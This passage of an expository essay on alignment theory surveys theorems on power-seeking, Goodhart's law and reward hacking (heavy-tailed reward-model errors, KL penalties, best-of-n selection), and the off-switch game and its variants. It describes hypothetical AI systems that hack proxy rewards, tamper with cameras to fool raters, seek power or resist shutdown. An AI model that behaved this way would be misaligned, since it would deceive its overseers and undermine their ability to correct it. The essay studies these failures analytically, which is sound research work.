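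Tarsney admits that the proof is elementary but argues that the result is informative. The result applies to survival if an agent that stays alive could always, by doing nothing, bring about the same outcomes as its death would. Under a stricter definition, where the new position expands the available lotteries in every direction, almost every random agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to gain more power.

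The simple definition also handles Dreamland better. Suppose the robot cares only about where it ends up and can still switch itself off later without penalty. Staying on then keeps every outcome that switching off offers, so the robot is more likely to stay on than to switch off, however many states we divide "off" into. The number of states affects only the size of the difference. If the robot tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it stays on with probability 5/6 when "off" is one state and 3/5 when "off" is eight.

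Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the simple definition rarely applies. We might hope for a measure that ranks every position by its power. Tarsney proves that no such ranking can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and compare three kinds of power:

| What the agent can do | Expected utility if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | Expected utility if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 |
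|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Choose any outcome with certainty | 1 | 1 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it prefers the first kind of power, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the second. Even if we treat all four outcomes alike, we can't tell which kind a random agent will choose unless we know something about its goals. Nothing in the informal thesis suggested this limit, and neither of Tarsney's definitions contains it.

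The last row is an exception because no agent can do better than being able to choose any outcome it likes, which Tarsney calls absolute power. No agent is likely to have it, but a position that comes close is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore more predictive for an AI system with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless its other prospects are already very good or the attempt would require it to give up too much.

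Even absolute power doesn't always come at other people's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence about what future AI systems will do if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything and pursuing power rules out a quiet private life.

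## Theorems about Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school that rewards teachers for test scores may end up with teachers who are good at drilling pupils for the test. Alignment theorists cite Goodhart's law as a reason to worry about any AI system that optimizes a proxy very hard.

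Strathern's sentence leaves open whether a measure that becomes a target is merely less useful or does harm, and whether this always happens. Several groups have tried to answer these questions with theorems, and the answers depend on conditions missing from her sentence.

### Value plus error

The simplest model is U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the true value and X is an error independent of V. To optimize the proxy, we keep only the cases in which U is above a threshold t. We then ask how the average V changes as t rises.

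Suppose a measure U is the sum of the true value V and an independent error X, both normally distributed with mean 0, and that V has variance 1 and X has variance 4. V contributes one fifth of the variance of U, so the expected V of a case with U = t is t/5, which is 1 for a score of 5 and 2 for a score of 10. Most of a high score is error on average, but selecting for higher scores always raises the expected V. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the correlation between U and V among the selected cases falls toward zero, though extremely slowly, as selection gets harder. The measure therefore becomes less informative about V among the cases that remain.

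Other kinds of error give different results. Suppose half of all teachers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and a school keeps those who score above t. A good teacher is kept if the error in their score exceeds t − 1, and a bad teacher is kept if it exceeds t.

| Distribution of the error | Good teachers among those scoring above 2 | Above 4 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
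| Exceeds x with probability e^(−x) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Exceeds x with probability 1/x² (for x above 1) | 80% | 64% | 55% |

With normal errors, an error above 10 is thousands of times rarer than one above 9, so almost no bad teachers pass. In the last row, an error above 10 is nearly as common as one above 9, so passing is only weak evidence that a teacher is good. The share of good teachers among those who pass therefore falls back toward 50%, the share the school would get by choosing at random.

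Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Their main condition is that the error is "subexponential", which roughly means that when two independent errors have a huge sum, nearly always just one of them is huge. If V's upper tail is also sufficiently lighter than the error's, the expected V returns to its ordinary average as t grows. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although it is only as bad as not selecting at all. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without limit.

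The boundary condition is the shape of the error's tail. Lakatos wanted to write hidden lemmas like this one into the theorem. People usually judge a proxy by its correlation with the goal. According to *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), when V is bounded and the error is independent, the tail determines whether selection can backfire, and the correlation affects how hard we have to select before it does.

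### Training with a penalty

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually penalize it for departing from the base model they started with. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give response x. Training maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its base. Developers hope that the reward model's errors will be small among responses the base model might plausibly have given.

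Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, limiting a policy's KL divergence from the base model doesn't limit its average reward. For any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy achieves that reward while staying within that divergence. For example, a policy could copy the base model, except that with probability 10/t it gives a response whose reward is above t. These responses alone contribute at least 10 to the average reward.

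| Reward level t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence if the base model exceeds t with probability 1/t² | If the probability is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty almost disappears and the gain in proxy reward remains. But the policy behaves like the base model 99,999 times in 100,000, so its true value V hardly improves unless V is also heavy-tailed.

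With light tails, the penalty works much better. The best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each response by e^(U/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This multiplier equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), and if X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. In the normal example, the expected V is 1/β, whatever the variance of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove for light tails that true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

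The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports experiments with a deliberately heavy-tailed proxy reward. Under a KL penalty, true reward rose at first, then collapsed as the proxy kept improving. Penalties based on Rényi divergence, which more strongly discourage concentrating on rare extreme responses, were more reliable.

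To see which theorem applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but a policy that output the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so it would be a poor way to exploit the KL penalty.

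These measurements are of the reward U, but the theorems on selection and on light tails depend on the error X. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them. Leo Gao and colleagues also found in 2023 that optimizing against a reward model eventually makes true performance worse, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

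### When the error depends on the value

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix from 2023, shows that if the error is independent of V, selection can never make the average V worse. For any fixed error x, a case passes if V is at least t − x, and keeping only the higher values of V can't lower their average. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall. By assuming independence, the model therefore excludes the outcome that worries alignment researchers most, in which optimizing the proxy does harm.

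Vanessa Kosoy made a related objection in a review of the original post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. Kosoy welcomed the use of mathematics but found the independence assumption implausible, because proxies typically fail by behaving differently in different circumstances. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world containing far more artificial faces than people. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one designed to manipulate the expert. The post acknowledges that independence fails in real life, since more complicated plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate.

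Weakening the assumption is difficult. Kwa and colleagues consider a normal V with variance 1 and an error that is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the expected V falls back to 0 under strong selection, but it actually approaches 1. Cases with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass, and as selection gets stronger, those smaller normal errors become far more likely than the larger ones other cases need. Selection therefore still raises V, but only up to a limit. If the error occurs only when V is between −1 and 0, the selected cases do concentrate near 0, which is the average. Both versions remove some of the error from the original normal example, yet both make selection work worse.

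When an evaluator's errors depend on a plan's quality, selecting the plans it scores highest can also do unlimited harm, even if it is right on average about plans of every quality. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes an evaluator that is equally likely to overrate or underrate a plan but makes much larger errors on worse plans, so the highest scores go mostly to terrible plans.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call their analysis "independence-free", though they work out only two particular kinds of dependence. In the first, V and X are jointly normal. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the expected V after strong selection is about

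t(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V varies more than the error, and conclude that V still grows without limit. Without that assumption, selection can lower the expected V. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the expected V is −t/4. However, this proxy was never a good measure of V, because the two were negatively correlated from the start. If V and X are jointly normal and the proxy is positively correlated with V, the proxy remains useful however hard we select.

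In the second case, V has an exponential distribution, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when V is small. Selection drives the expected V down to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. So once we drop independence, the tail condition isn't enough to determine how selection affects V. We also need to know which values of V occur with extreme errors.

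### Errors in current reward models

Researchers can study this directly with questions that have right answers. In "best-of-n" selection, a language model gives n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) compares the scores of right and wrong answers. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and both have normally distributed scores, so neither has a heavy tail. Right answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Above a score of 4, right answers outnumber wrong ones by seven to one. Above 6 they are equally common, and above 8 wrong answers are over 100 times as common as right ones.

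Yano and colleagues used leading open reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had higher variance. This suggests that scores that look normally distributed offer little protection against Goodhart's law.

Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six combinations, all of which involved writing code, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. With one reward model, picking the highest-scoring of the 32 responses lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points compared with picking at random. A Starling model the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues tested did almost as badly.

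These failures are uncommon, but scores alone may not reveal them. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating the upper tail of the reward for each prompt and using that estimate to decide how cautiously to select. Gui and colleagues couldn't compare their method with this one directly, but they found that the spread of the top scores predicted failures no better than chance. Their own measure predicted failures well, but it requires knowing which responses are correct. They also prove that no finite sample can rule out a later decline, because rarer responses may determine the outcome under harder selection. Developers can therefore check the tail only as far as their data goes, unlike a town that can check Black's condition on voters' preferences before a vote.

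### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without any random error. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered proxies that omit some things we care about, in a model where resources are limited and getting more of anything uses some of them. They proved that maximizing such a proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, since any resources spent there could go to something the proxy includes. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a department that maximizes its number of publications and stops spending time making them significant.

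We need another premise to conclude that this outcome is bad. Neth argues that the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used is too weak, because the lowest possible level may not be very low, and too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Neth proposes assuming instead that the proxy omits something that is now above its minimum, and that every attainable outcome with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present. It follows at once that maximizing the proxy leads to an outcome worse than the present.

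This last step comes close to relabeling, because it combines the premise that an outcome is bad with the earlier theorem that we will reach that outcome. But the earlier theorem has real content, and we can discuss Neth's premise without knowing anything about optimization. For example, we can ask whether any number of worthless papers would make up for losing the good ones.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents another theorem as a formalization of Goodhart's law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless specifying the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxies lead to better results than we have today. The boundary condition here is the agent's capability, which is not part of the additive model.

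### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy would be safe under any amount of optimization. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward, and "unhackable" if no such change exists. Wentworth hoped for definitions that keep working under hard optimization, and an unhackable proxy would do so by definition.

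In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot could switch from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic, which raises the proxy but lowers the true value. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom seems safe. Any change that raises it adds at least one clean room and at worst makes the kitchen dirty, so the total doesn't fall.

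That argument assumes the robot never randomizes. Suppose it cleans the whole house with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. Its expected true reward is 1.2 and its expected proxy reward is 0.8. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies (those that may randomize), two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same score, or if both rank all policies in the same order. Their abstract mentions only the constant case. Skalse's later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, gives a simple proof for policies that can remember the past. If two non-constant rewards are unhackable, some policy is best for both and another is worst for both. Choosing randomly between these two,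 with the right probability, matches any other policy's score on either reward. If the true reward and the proxy require different probabilities, a probability in between scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other. In the robot's case, cleaning only the attic scores the same as a one-third chance of cleaning everything on the true reward, but the same as a one-half chance on the proxy. A 0.4 chance therefore scores higher than cleaning only the attic on the true reward and lower on the proxy. For an unhackable pair, the two probabilities must always be equal, which means that both rewards rank all policies alike.

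The theorem does more than rename the claim, since the definition doesn't mention randomization and the two-room proxy looked safe without it. But the theorem also shows that "hackable" covers far more than people ordinarily mean by it. A proxy that values the kitchen at 0.999 instead of 1 is hackable, though the difference is too small to worry about. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". The definition also counts a proxy as hackable when some policy scores badly on it and extremely well on the true reward. As they remark, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little that the proxy would discourage this.

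The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because each of these sets contains some policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it. If we allow only finitely many policies, such as the robot's eight ways of cleaning without randomizing, there are always exceptions that look useful. But Skalse points out in the summary that we can generally get these exceptions by changing the true reward very slightly, so they are unlikely to help anyone who needs a much simpler proxy.

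A better response is to redefine hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition from Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy. The proxy is hackable if maximizing it gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. A robot that maximizes the two-room proxy and ignores the kitchen earns a true reward of 2. If the base policy cleans each room half the time, it earns 1.5, so the proxy isn't hackable. If the base policy cleans each room 80% of the time, it earns 2.4, so the same proxy is hackable. This definition doesn't guarantee anything about what happens during training, but it can distinguish harmful proxies from merely imperfect ones.

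## Choosing which claims to prove

Most alignment researchers believed Goodhart's law before anyone proved theorems about it, but they still learned from the theorems that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution. Turner's 2019 theorem about power and behavior also stated something its readers already believed, but it turned out to contain a tautology. Theorists would waste less effort if they could tell in advance which kind of result they would get. Nobody has a reliable way to do this, but several researchers have published advice that we can turn into questions to ask before starting.

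### Proving the obvious

A closed loop drawn on a sheet of paper without crossing itself separates an inside from an outside. Camille Jordan published a proof of this in 1887. The proof is easy for loops made of straight segments. A straight line from any point to the edge of the paper, avoiding the loop's corners, crosses the loop an odd number of times if the point is inside and an even number if it is outside. But the Jordan curve theorem covers every continuous loop, including fractals that some straight lines cross infinitely many times, so counting crossings can fail. Mathematicians disagreed for decades about whether Jordan's proof was complete. The proof that Thomas Hales had a computer check in 2005 ran to about 60,000 lines.

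That work was useful, even though nobody doubted the claim, because a very similar claim about three dimensions is false. We can always stretch the sheet of paper, as if it were rubber, until the loop becomes a circle. It seems just as obvious that we can stretch the space around any deformed sphere until the sphere is round. In 1924 James Alexander described a counterexample, a sphere with horns that split into smaller horns, which reach around each other and split again, without end. A loop of string around one of these horns can't slip off, though it could slip off any round ball. Both claims are equally intuitive, so it took a proof and a counterexample to show that only the first is true.

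Not every proof of an obvious claim adds insight. Jordan's theorem would only have renamed the claim if he had defined a loop as a line that separates an inside from an outside.

### What other researchers recommend

Gilboa and colleagues, who value axioms for their power to persuade, also suggest which economic models to axiomatize first. They prefer general frameworks to specific theories, but they don't measure generality by counting the cases a theory covers. Suppose a theorist assumes von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom only for lotteries whose prizes are prime numbers of dollars. Everyone who obeys the full axiom also obeys the restricted one, so the restricted axiom covers more people, but hardly anyone would find it interesting. Excluding lotteries with probabilities below 10% would make more sense, since experiments show that people have trouble with small probabilities.

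A theory of games with exactly 23 players is odd for the same reason. It covers every decision by a single person, since the other 22 players can do nothing, but readers will wonder why the theorist chose 23 and whether other numbers failed. A restriction should have some justification besides making the proof work. One condition in the power-seeking theorems is doubtful by this standard, because the proof needs it but we have no independent reason to expect real environments to meet it. It often fails if the agent can undo a move.

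Gilboa and colleagues also prefer axioms that describe rational behavior, meaning behavior that people wouldn't want to change after seeing an analysis of it. Economists readily accept the axiom that someone who believes p and "if p then q" will also believe q, although everyone sometimes fails to draw the conclusion. Nobody would accept an axiom that the same person believes q is false. To understand those mistakes, we would study how they depend on people's education, the topic and how much time they had.

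This advice suits claims about agents that notice and correct their errors, like the owner of the mugs who spots the missing $3. It suits other alignment problems less well. For example, theorists found a simple condition that determines when errors in teachers' scores lead to choosing bad teachers, even though nobody would endorse that choice.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, starts with stories about how AI training could fail, rather than with axioms. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between proposing a way to train an AI system and looking for a plausible story in which the resulting system deceives people and resists correction. One proposal is to train a model to predict what cameras will show if the AI carries out a plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans that they would rate highly. In Christiano's story, the AI finds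 a plan that tampers with the cameras so that they show something wonderful. He doesn't know how likely this is, but one plausible story is enough for him to reject the proposal and look for a better one.

Christiano then adds details to the story to see whether it still makes sense. In one story, the AI predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom, which turned out to be impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He thinks the problem remains if the AI uses a less detailed model that people still find alien. His method resembles Lakatos's use of counterexamples. It is fast because thinking of one failure is often easier than working out how a system will behave in general.

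Christiano compares this to the beginnings of modern cryptography. Researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as semantic security. Roughly, semantic security requires that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help anyone learn anything about its contents. He still doesn't expect a literal proof that an AI system is safe. At best, he expects convincing arguments and some years in which people try to find a failure story and can't.

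This method's weakness is that "plausible" has no definition. Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't, which could lead him to reject methods that would work in practice. People may also fail to find a story only because they lack imagination. Cryptographers missed attacks even with precise definitions. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that attackers could recover secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them, which standard security proofs did not cover.

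Christiano's estimates support doing experiments alongside theory. He put the chance of finding a strategy that appears to work at 25–50%, and thought it about equally likely that there would be no big theoretical insights and only empirical work would matter. There is also a case for putting experiments first. Engineers built steam engines for over a century before physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics. In alignment, theorists who assumed that a reward model's errors are independent of true value could already have seen from Gao's experiments that the assumption was doubtful.

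Turing described a universal computer before anyone had built one, and theory can likewise address alignment claims about systems that don't exist yet or failures that people might not be able to undo. Experiments should probably come first when current systems show the problem and developers can recover from it. Theory is more useful for deciding which experimental results will still hold for more capable systems.

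### Four questions

Before trying to prove a claim, a theorist could ask:

1. Could a nearby version of the claim be false?
2. Do informed people disagree about its conditions?
3. Would a failed proof change what anyone does?
4. Can anyone check the assumptions in real systems?

The easiest question to investigate is usually whether a similar version of the claim is false. We can change one condition and look for a counterexample with two or three states. Shah's example of college and trade school refutes the expected link between power and behavior with only three careers. But small cases can mislead. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but equals 41² when n = 40. A false version matters only if somebody might believe it, so the axiom about prime-numbered prizes isn't worth testing.

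We could answer the second question by asking several colleagues separately when they think the claim fails. If their answers conflict, either at least one of them is wrong, and a proof may show which, or they are using a word in different senses, as people once did with "confirm". Agreement is less informative, because colleagues often learned the claim from the same sources. Many people who cited the coherence argument had overlooked completeness, so a survey of them would have found little disagreement.

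To answer the third question, we have to estimate what a proof would be worth. Suppose a team plans to spend 1,000 hours on a design that works only if a certain claim is true, and is 90% sure of the claim. If attempting a proof would reliably reveal whether the claim was false, it would save the team 100 hours on average, so the attempt is worth up to 100 hours of work. If the team would go ahead whatever the result, the attempt is worth nothing to them. The theorist therefore has to find out what the developers would do, which they may not know themselves. A failed attempt can also be difficult to interpret, because the claim may be true but hard to prove. This kind of estimate also undervalues results that become useful later. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy thought nobody had found a military use for number theory, which militaries now use to protect their communications.

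Checking assumptions is often the step that takes the most work, because it may require experiments. Gilboa and colleagues point out that economic theories assume we could observe what people would buy at any prices, but nobody will ever observe what a household buys when a car costs $10 and gasoline costs $5,000 a gallon. AI developers can observe more than economists can, because they can present a model with thousands of hypothetical choices, though the model may choose differently when the choices are real.

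A theorist can also protect an assumption by redefining its terms. The economist Amartya Sen described someone who always takes the second-largest apple to avoid looking greedy. This person takes the medium apple when there are three sizes, but the small one when only medium and small are left, so no ranking of apples fits these choices. If we count "a medium apple while looking greedy" as a separate outcome, a ranking fits again, but now we need data on how greedy people think each choice makes them look. The fourth question favors assumptions that are easy to measure over assumptions that matter. Hahn found the first welfare theorem valuable although real economies don't meet its assumptions, because he could ask people who relied on the theorem to defend those assumptions.

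### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the argument that AI systems will resist being switched off as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines whether making a robot unsure what its owner wants could remedy this. Such a robot might let its owner switch it off, because the owner's choice to do so would show that the robot was about to do something bad.

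In the game, the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it has incomplete information about how much the human would value a particular action. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
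|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a human who is always right | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask a human who tosses a coin | 5 on average | −5 on average | 1 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is always right, asking the human is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or doing nothing. Asking is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. Let U be the action's value. Asking yields the average of max(U, 0), acting without asking yields the average of U, and doing nothing yields zero. The first can't be smaller than either of the others, whatever the probabilities.

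If we apply McDermott's renaming test, we are left with the familiar fact that a free and accurate answer can't make your decision worse on average. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning is exactly analogous. Their contribution was to treat the off switch as a source of information and then ask what happens when that information is unreliable.

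If the human makes the wrong decision at rate e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. The value of asking is

0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e.

This falls below 2, the value of acting, once e exceeds 0.4, which is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. When good and bad actions have equal stakes, as here, a robot that leans toward acting should ask only if the human makes fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should ask only someone who is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

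So the robot has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more confident. At 60% confidence, asking a perfect judge gains 4 compared with acting, but at 99% it gains only 0.1, and even a short delay could outweigh that gain. A designer could make the robot less confident than its evidence warrants, but the robot may then ask when acting would be better. Suppose the action has a 99% chance of being good, the human errs 10% of the time, and the robot estimates the chance at only 60%. It will ask, and the expected value is 8.9 instead of the 9.8 it would get by acting.

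Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs less when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more mistakes. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with shutdown worth zero. If β is 10, the human is wrong 27% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, but 48% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. Assuming that higher stakes reduce errors is reasonable for familiar decisions, but less convincing for the ones that worry alignment researchers, because an AI's most consequential plans may also be the hardest to understand.

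The game does well on the first three questions. The claim becomes false if we replace the perfect human with a fallible one. Informed people disagreed. Some thought an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, while Omohundro thought most goals would give it a reason to. A designer deciding whether to build uncertainty into a system's goals could use the result.

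The fourth question is harder to answer. Developers can measure how often people make mistakes on tasks with known answers. But the model also assumes that the robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, and nobody knows how to ensure or verify that for a capable system. We can therefore use the game to work out what a robot with the right goal would do, but not how to give it that goal.

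### Changing one assumption at a time

Replacing the perfect human with a fallible one is an example of robustness analysis, in which we change a model's assumptions to find out which of its conclusions depend on them. The biologist Richard Levins recommended this in 1966 for population biology, where every model is too simple to be true. He argued that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any of the simplifications.

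Several groups have done this with the off-switch game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reconsidered how to model the human's mistakes. Ryan Carey dropped the assumption that the robot and the human have the same payoffs, and Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that the main results hold only if the robot loses nothing by asking the human. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues noticed another assumption, that the human knows everything the AI knows. They kept the human perfectly rational and gave both players the same payoffs, but let each know something the other didn't.

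In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
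| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. On the old system, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On the new system, it would be worth 2, so the person agrees. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any request is about modern code, and agrees only on the new system. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Always asking is therefore not the best policy, even though the person is rational and the assistant wants exactly what the person wants.

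Garber and colleagues also proved that the original result still holds in two cases. If the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, always asking is still among the best policies, even if neither knows everything. The same is true if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could always decide correctly, for an average payoff of 2. These conditions are useful because they concern what each side knows, which developers can partly control.

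Giving the human more information doesn't necessarily make the AI ask more often. Garber and colleagues describe a version with three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. The person can then refuse code B on version 1.0 and allow it on version 1.1, which raises the average to 4/3. Similarly, letting the AI send one more message can change the best policy from always asking to almost never asking. A developer who had proved only the two boundary conditions might have expected any step toward them to help.

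Much of this depends on the person inferring something from the fact that the AI asked. Garber and colleagues therefore also considered a person who ignores what the request reveals. Giving this person more information could still make the AI ask less often, so this surprising effect doesn't require sophisticated reasoning by the person.

The File Deletion Game is less alarming than the phrase "avoiding shutdown" suggests. An assistant that runs a routine command without asking permission counts as disabling its off switch, because the model represents both as the same action. This is nearly a trivial example, and the person is better off by the model's payoffs. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoffs may omit some of what people want, such as keeping control. They also leave open whether examples like theirs are common in practice.

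One weakness of robustness analysis is that all the models may share a false assumption, as Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins in 1993. For example, if every version of the off-switch game assumes that the robot cares what the human wants, we learn nothing about a robot that doesn't, however much we vary the human's errors and knowledge.

The other is that changes may matter only in combination. In the first example, a human who errs 30% of the time reduces the value of asking from 6 to 3, and a delay that costs 2 reduces it from 6 to 4. With either change alone, the robot should still ask, because acting is worth only 2. But with both changes, asking is worth 1, and the robot should act. Someone who changed one assumption at a time would have thought the result was safe. Ten assumptions give 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, which used to be too many to test.

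### When proofs are cheap

Until recently, choosing a claim to prove often meant committing to months of work. An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model solved open mathematics problems, and OpenAI released the solutions in August 2026. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding them took roughly $2,000 of computing, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Each result in OpenAI's October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors.

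Formal checking also takes much less time than it used to. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. If a page of research is 20 times as hard, a person would need 132,800 hours to formalize a 166-page paper by OpenAI, or about 66 years of full-time work. OpenAI formalized it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even a factor of 2 would mean 13,280 hours of human work.

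Suppose a theorist needs 10 hours to choose a statement and check its definitions, and another 100 hours to prove it. The theorist can finish 18 theorems in a year of 2,000 working hours. If a machine does the proofs, the number rises to 200, and the theorist spends the whole year choosing statements and checking their definitions.

How much a theorist gains from machine proof depends on whether the difficulty is in the proof or in the definitions. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean code, and the Xena post describes running out of memory while compiling it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. But a mathematician can read the statement of the theorem in a minute. The statement of the Hodge conjecture, by contrast, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library doesn't yet contain, so there is a lot to check even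 without a proof. Alignment theorems tend to have short proofs and disputed definitions, so machine proof saves less of the work.

A proof can sometimes help confirm that a statement is correct. The Xena post describes the proof of the classification of finite simple groups as by far the best evidence that its statement is correct. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, so if someone had defined one of them wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. In alignment theory, however, a bad definition often makes a theorem easier to prove. For example, if we let utility depend on everything an agent has ever done, it becomes easier to prove that every agent maximizes utility.

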